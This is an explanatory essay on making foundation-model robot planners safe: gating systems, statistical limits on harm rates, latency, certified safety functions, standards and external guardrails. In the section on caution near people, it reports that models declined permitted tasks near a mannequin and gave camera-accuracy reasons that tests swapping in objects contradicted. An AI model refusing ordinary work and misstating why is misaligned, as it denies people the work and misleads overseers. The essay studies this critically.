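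The Execution-time Hazard tasks measure whether the robot notices a new danger and stops, which is useful for an arm, but they don't test rerouting. If a cat jumps into the basket, the robot succeeds by stopping with the dumbbell in its gripper. It gets no extra credit for waiting until the cat leaves or for putting the dumbbell on the table.

Gemini was no safer in these tasks with LEASH than without it. One possible reason is that the action gate checks a movement only before it starts, and the commit gate covers only pouring and opening the gripper. If a hand appears below a knife during an approved movement, neither gate checks the scene again until the next step.

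### What zero harms in 13 runs can show

Four of the planners caused no harm in 13 physical runs with LEASH. If the true harm rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 13, p = 1 − 0.794, or about 21%. A planner that caused harm in one of every five such tasks would still cause no harm in 13 tasks about 5% of the time.

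Astra's physical result alone could be luck. It had two harmful runs without LEASH, and at the same harm rate it would have had none in the next 13 runs about 11% of the time. The combined results for Astra, Sol, Opus and Gemini are much stronger, with 12 harmful runs out of 52 without LEASH and none out of 52 with it.

In simulation, Astra caused no harm in 276 runs, which puts an upper limit of 1.1% on its harm rate. But the runs were not fully independent, because they were three repeats of 92 tasks, which were variations on 19 basic scenes. If repeats of a task always had the same outcome, the limit would be 3.2%. If all variations of a scene also had the same outcome, it would be about 15%. To show that a harm rate is below 1%, engineers would need 299 independent runs without harm.

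These limits also apply only to tasks like the ones tested. RoboRisk puts a hazard in every task, so a robot in an ordinary home should cause harm less often per task. But it would also meet hazards the benchmark doesn't include.

### Too much caution near people

The other two physical Plan Repair tasks used a mannequin to represent a person. In one task the robot had to carry a cleaver past a hand, and in the other it had to put a small knife on the table near a hand. Astra, Sol, Opus and Gemini never finished either task, with or without LEASH. Without it, they declined before moving the arm, while a few runs with it began with a small movement and then stopped. Grok attempted both tasks without LEASH, and both runs counted as harm.

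Astra had been much more likely to attempt these tasks in simulation. Without LEASH, it safely carried sharp or heavy objects past a person's arm in 16 of 18 runs and handed over sharp tools in 14 of 18. Zhu and colleagues call this difference the Human-Presence Gap.

When asked why they had declined, the models cited problems such as limited camera accuracy and calibration errors. But the same models, using the same cameras, started immediately when the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overly cautious around people.

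This caution can raise a model's score in the sudden-hazard tests. In both physical ones, a hand enters the basket while the robot is carrying a blade, and stopping counts as success. A model that refuses to do anything near a hand would pass both. In a kitchen, though, the robot would still be holding a knife over the basket, and someone would have to take the knife away or tell the robot where to put it.

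### How long each step takes

Fast reviewers make the gates practical. In early tests, GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds per review, and a task needed ten or more reviews, so reviewing alone would have taken over three minutes. Zhu and colleagues later put Luna's time at about 12 seconds, compared with 1.5 to 2 seconds for Jev. With Jev as the reviewer, the average run by Astra or Sol took 249 seconds, compared with 245 without LEASH. Ten reviews would take at least 15 seconds, so the runs with LEASH were probably shorter in other ways, for example because dangerous tasks were refused sooner.

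The planner takes far longer than Jev. On 74 matched tasks, Du and colleagues measured a median of 31.9 seconds between an observation and Astra's next action, 290 times the 0.11 seconds for the VLA π₀.₅. Zhu and colleagues report that NVIDIA found a similar gap on another set of tasks, about 285 times the latency per call. One command from Astra can cover a longer movement than one from π₀.₅, so the difference in total task time may be smaller. But a hand can reach into a basket in about a second, long before Astra's next action.

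Astra can also review another model's plan instead of producing every movement. The robotics company Galbot tried this with the model π₀.₅ in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). π₀.₅ proposes 50 control steps, and Astra either executes the first one to fifteen of them or replaces them with a correction of up to five steps. In the tests, 85.6% of the executed steps followed π₀.₅'s plan and 14.4% came from Astra. Astra's reviews improved success in simulation, but the arm still has to wait for each one, and Astra doesn't look at the scene again until the approved steps have finished.

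Simulated tests can hide such delays, because a simulator can pause while the model computes. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) emulates a robot that keeps moving while the model computes. It counts a safety violation if the robot moves a bystander object more than 2 cm or presses with more than 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15 kg object, on something it shouldn't. Running a sudden-hazard test this way would show whether Astra can stop for a cat that jumps into the basket while the model is choosing its next movement.

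## Fitting the replanner into a certified safety system

A factory where people work beside a robot can't depend on a model like Astra to stop the arm, because the model is slow and nobody knows how often it would fail. The factory relies instead on certified safety functions, which detect a dangerous condition and bring the machine to a safe state. A safety function includes every part needed to do this, from the sensor to the brakes. Manufacturers often have an outside body assess these parts, and according to the consultancy Gofore (2025), this assessment is sometimes what people mean by safety certification.

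Engineers rate a safety function by how rarely it has a dangerous failure, one that leaves it unable to act when needed. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, has performance levels (PL) from a to e. At PL d, the function must average fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. IEC 61508, the basic standard for safety-related electronics and software, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and SIL 2 has the same limit.

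### How an industrial robot responds to a person

ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), the safety standard for industrial robots, lists the main responses. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person approaches and makes a protective stop if they come too close. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch the person, but only gently enough not to injure them. A monitored standstill keeps the motors powered while a safety function checks that the robot doesn't move.

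For speed and separation monitoring, a simplified version of the required distance is

S = w·(t + b) + v·t + s,

where w is the person's walking speed, v is the robot's speed, t is the time to detect the person and react, b is the braking time and s is the braking distance. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes in 0.3 s over 0.15 m. It then has to start reacting when the person is 0.89 m away, plus a margin for sensor errors. If a VLM took two seconds to detect the person, the distance would grow to 5.8 m, and the robot would spend much of its day stopped.

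Mantis Robotics (2026) sells an arm that works this way without a fence. The company says that the arm measures its distance from nearby objects and adjusts its speed, and that all 47 of its safety functions are certified to PL d. It credits "Physical AI" for the arm's abilities but doesn't say whether a learned model performs any of the certified functions.

These safety functions measure distance, speed and force, so they would not stop a household robot from handing a toddler a knife if the robot stayed within its limits for all three. A foundation model could recognize that danger, but someone would then have to decide how much authority to give the model.

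### When cutting the power is dangerous

An industrial arm can usually lock its brakes, switch off its motors, and then stay safe without relying on software. A balancing robot has no such safe state. If a 1.7 m humanoid toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. A drone that lost power at a height of 20 m would hit the ground two seconds later at about 20 m/s.

ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", including humanoids and robot dogs. According to the proposal, as summarized in MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots. The new standard will not cover flying robots or robots in homes.

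A humanoid could respond to an alarm by lowering itself to the ground before it switches off. Its balance controller would then be part of the safety function, because it would have to keep working until the robot is on the ground. That would make certification harder, particularly if the alarm went off because the same controller was failing.

### Letting an untrusted planner drive

Runtime assurance lets a robot use a planner that nobody can certify. As in a backup-based safety filter, the untrusted planner controls the robot until a monitor detects that its next command would prevent a simple, trusted controller from taking over safely. A switch then hands control to the trusted controller. Engineers have to certify only the monitor, the switch, the trusted controller, and the sensors and actuators those parts use.

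When to switch to the trusted controller depends on that controller, not on how well the planner has done so far. If a drone needs 1.3 m to stop, the switch must happen at least 1.3 m from a wall.

ISO 10218-1 includes a restart interlock, which keeps a stopped robot still until set conditions are met. A VLM may find a new path during a protective stop, but the robot shouldn't follow it until the certified system allows a restart.

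This arrangement is simple when the trusted monitor can detect the hazard itself. A laser scanner can detect a person in the way, but not a fire on a landing pad. If only the VLM can recognize the fire, the VLM is part of the safety function for fires, even with a certified switch after it.

Designers can reduce the problem by letting the VLM add restrictions but never remove them. In AlphaAdj, for example, the caution score can lower the approach speed but can't raise it above a cap, so a mistaken score leaves the certified limits intact. The VLM may still miss a fire, so engineers can't claim a certified level of protection against fires, only that the robot is no less safe than it would be without the VLM.

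### Stop, recover, replan, escalate

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) combines a learned planner with such a switch and specifies what happens after the switch intervenes. A VLA, a conventional planner and a library of skills propose 16 short movements. A world model called a JEPA predicts each movement's outcome as a list of internal features instead of an image. Small networks use those features to estimate progress and collision risk, and the software ranks the movements by these estimates.

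A separate shield with no learned parts then checks each movement against constraints such as collision avoidance, joint limits, stability and the ability to brake safely afterwards. The robot executes the highest-ranked movement that passes. Zhong and colleagues keep the shield separate because a collision penalty, however large, can't stop a badly mistaken model from ranking a dangerous movement first.

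If no movement passes, the robot goes through four steps:

1. **Stop.** It performs a braking maneuver that engineers verified in advance.
2. **Recover.** It reverses its recent motion to the last state in which at least one movement passed.
3. **Replan.** It asks for more and more varied proposals over a shorter horizon.
4. **Escalate.** It asks a person to take over remotely and saves the recorded data.

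Stopping before replanning suits an arm or a wheeled robot, which can stand still while it replans, but not a car in a fast lane. The paper assumes that the robot can stop safely from every state in which it operates. A drone or a humanoid would need some other maneuver in place of the stop.

Zhong and colleagues tested the framework in simulation, with 600 episodes per configuration, but not on a real robot:

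| Configuration | Task success | Collisions | Stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Shield without learned ranking | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Learned ranking without shield | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Random choice with shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

Most of the reduction in collisions came from the shield. Adding the learned ranking prevented only six more collisions in 600 episodes, which could be chance. It also raised task success by seven percentage points, a gain that is probably real. The full system still collided in 18 episodes. The shield guarantees only that each movement passes its checks, and like a CBF it can't account for hazards missing from its model.

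I included the last column because Zhong and colleagues insist that researchers report how often a robot uses its fallback alongside how often it collides. A robot that stops at every opportunity will have a low collision rate but get no work done. The random configuration partly illustrates this problem, since it collided less often than learned ranking without a shield but completed only about half as many tasks.

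The paper also calls for reporting a separate figure for each of the four steps, but the results combine them, so they don't show whether reversing or replanning helped. People intervened in 12% of the full system's episodes, but the system used the fallback in only 8%, so some interventions must have happened for other reasons.

Speed matters less here than in systems that wait for a model, because the shield never waits for the ranking. A typical decision took 590 ms on the robot's computer, while the shield took 14 ms. With a nearby server, decisions took 165 ms and 0.4% timed out. At that pace, a robot deciding continuously would time out about every 40 seconds and then continue with only the planner and the shield.

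### What the rules require of a learned component

The general standards for functional safety "do not comprehensively address" AI in safety-critical systems, according to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body. Committees are working on this, but slowly. The next edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Carole Franklin of the trade association A3 gave May 2028 as the target for ISO 25785-1, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

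| Rule | Status | Learned component with a safety role |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1, industrial robots | Published in February 2025 | No separate clause on AI, so the general requirements for safety functions apply |
| ISO 13849-1, machine controls | In use | The complete safety function has to reach the required performance level |
| IEC 61508, electronics and software | Second edition (2010) in use, third in preparation | The draft third edition refers to ISO/IEC TS 22440 for extra requirements |
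| ISO/IEC TS 22440, AI and functional safety | In preparation; comments on the draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026 | Will contain those extra requirements |
| ISO 25785-1, balancing robots | Committee draft | The published scope concerns stability and doesn't mention AI |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Adopted in 2023, to apply from January 2027 | Outside assessment for some machine-learning safety components |

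ISO 10218-1 sets lower requirements for very weak robots. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, says these usually need only performance level (PL) b, while most industrial robots have to meet higher levels. A learned component that meets the requirements for a small, light arm may therefore not meet those for a large one.

The draft of IEC 61508 sorts algorithms into classes. Class I algorithms can be developed and checked with established methods. According to BSI, the draft applies to class II algorithms only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. A VLM with billions of learned parameters would be in class II at best, so engineers who want to give it a safety role are waiting for ISO/IEC TS 22440, which isn't finished.

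TS 22440 will also help engineers who keep the model out of the safety function. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its scope includes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI that helps engineers design or verify safety functions. A VLM that decides when to stop a robot is part of the safety function. If the VLM only plans paths, it needs a conventional safety function around it, such as a certified speed limit, as in runtime assurance.

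The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is less clear whether that includes a model whose parameters are fixed before sale. ISO 25785-1 may eventually help manufacturers show that they comply, and ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026) lists the draft European version under the regulation. But the EU hasn't cited it as a harmonized standard, so following the draft doesn't yet create a legal presumption of compliance.

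### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose a company wanted to show by testing alone that a VLM meets the PL d limit. The zero-harm calculation for the LEASH runs also works with hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the number of failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence is

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

With λ at one failure per million hours, T is about three million hours. Running day and night, a single robot would need 342 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 1,000 would need about four months. One dangerous failure during that time would raise T to about 4.7 million hours.

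Astra's 276 simulated runs without harm under LEASH total roughly 19 hours, at about 249 seconds each. An example in *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) also illustrates the gap, with a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time but still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. Most of those mistakes would be harmless, but at that rate of movement the PL d limit allows only one dangerous failure in about 417 million movements.

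The test hours also have to include hazards. If a fire breaks out once in 10,000 hours, three million hours include about 300 fires. Even if the model recognized all of them, engineers could conclude only that it misses fewer than about 1% of fires. If the company replaces the model after six months, it can't assume that the old results apply to the new one.

Manufacturers of conventional safety functions calculate failure rates from data on sensors, relays and other parts, add redundancy, and follow a prescribed process for writing and checking the software. Nobody has comparable data on the parts of a neural network, and its errors don't come from random wear. If the network misreads a certain kind of scene once, it will probably misread similar scenes again, in every robot that runs the same model.

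### Guardrails outside the model or safety inside it

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that safety mechanisms have to be separate from the model they guard. Their design has a decision gate, which rejects plans that make no sense in context, and an action gate, which limits the commands that reach the motors. The model can't bypass either gate, and engineers can test or replace one without retraining the rest.

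Two strict gates can interfere with each other. In a hypothetical example from Kim and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing there holding the pan. Kim and colleagues would instead represent the danger as a zone around the child, with a radius of 1 m for a hot object and 0.3 m for an ordinary one. The action gate slows the robot and sends it to a more distant counter, and the decision gate stops the task only if the action gate can't keep the robot outside the zone.

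The alternative is to train the policy itself to behave safely. SafeVLA (2025) does this for VLAs with constrained reinforcement learning, which maximizes expected task reward while keeping the expected penalty for unsafe behavior below a limit. This helps with replanning because a VLA may keep generating the same movement after a filter blocks it, as probably happened when the arm held still in the battery tests by Cao and colleagues. A policy that has learned to avoid the hazard should need fewer corrections, and it adds no delay while the robot is running.

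Kim and colleagues argue that training improves typical behavior but provides nothing to stop the robot when the model is wrong. Training data rarely contain catastrophic failures, and what the model learned may not hold in a new environment. The limit in constrained training also applies only to the average over many runs. If a collision counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01 per run, a policy that collides in one run out of 100 meets the limit.

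Separate guardrails have their own weaknesses, some of which Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A decision gate that uses a foundation model may make the same mistakes as the planner. It may also respond too late, so Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate apply cautious limits in the meantime. The paper argues from examples and doesn't measure how much safer the complete design would be.

The two approaches are compatible, and certification is a reason to use both. Engineers can make their safety case for a simple outer layer and use training to keep the robot from constantly triggering it. The simulation by Zhong and colleagues is consistent with this, although it used a learned ranking rather than a retrained policy.

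### Halos and Agility's Digit

NVIDIA sells hardware for keeping the safety layer separate. NVIDIA says its Halos system for robots runs on IGX Thor, a computer module with a "safety island" that has its own power supply, clocks and connections and is physically isolated from the processors that run AI models. It describes the island as capable of SIL 3, which is stricter than SIL 2. Software can also divide the module into virtual machines, one for AI and another for safety-critical functions.

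NVIDIA says Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the module and its software into a system for detecting people. The isolation should keep a crashed or overloaded AI model from disabling the safety software. Isolation doesn't make the detection reliable, because a detector will miss the same people on any chip. The SIL 3 figure applies to the island, not to the software Agility runs on the module.

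NVIDIA also leads the committees working on IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440, and it has a commercial interest in rules that its products can meet. Digit, which walks on two legs, still needs a safe way to stop once it has detected someone, and the standard for stopping such robots is still a committee draft.
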